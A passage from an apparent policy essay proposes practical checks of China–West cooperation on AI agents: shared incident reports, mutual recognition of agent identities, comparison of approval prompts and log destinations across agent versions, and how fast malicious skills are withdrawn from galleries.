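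A shared incident report would describe a real failure, identify the software version and cause, and list what owners should do. Announcing a channel for such reports, or making a practice call, wouldn't count. Both countries' security agencies already refer to software flaws by the same international catalogue numbers, which gives them a starting point.

One way to test whether the two systems recognise each other's agent identities is to use an agent registered in one to make an ordinary purchase in the other. If the purchase works without a local phone number or a second registration, they do. If it works only through a company with offices in both countries, the systems have a connection that a single government could cut off.

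Researchers could buy the Chinese and international versions of the same agent and give both the same 50 jobs on their default settings. They would record when each version asks for approval, what it logs and where it sends the log. If both ask for approval at similar points but send their logs to different places, that would suggest the companies had agreed on safety but not on supervision.

When ClawHub withdraws a malicious skill, Tencent and other Chinese companies should remove it from their galleries too, and warnings that start in China should reach the West just as quickly. This doesn't require a treaty, and anyone can time how long it takes.
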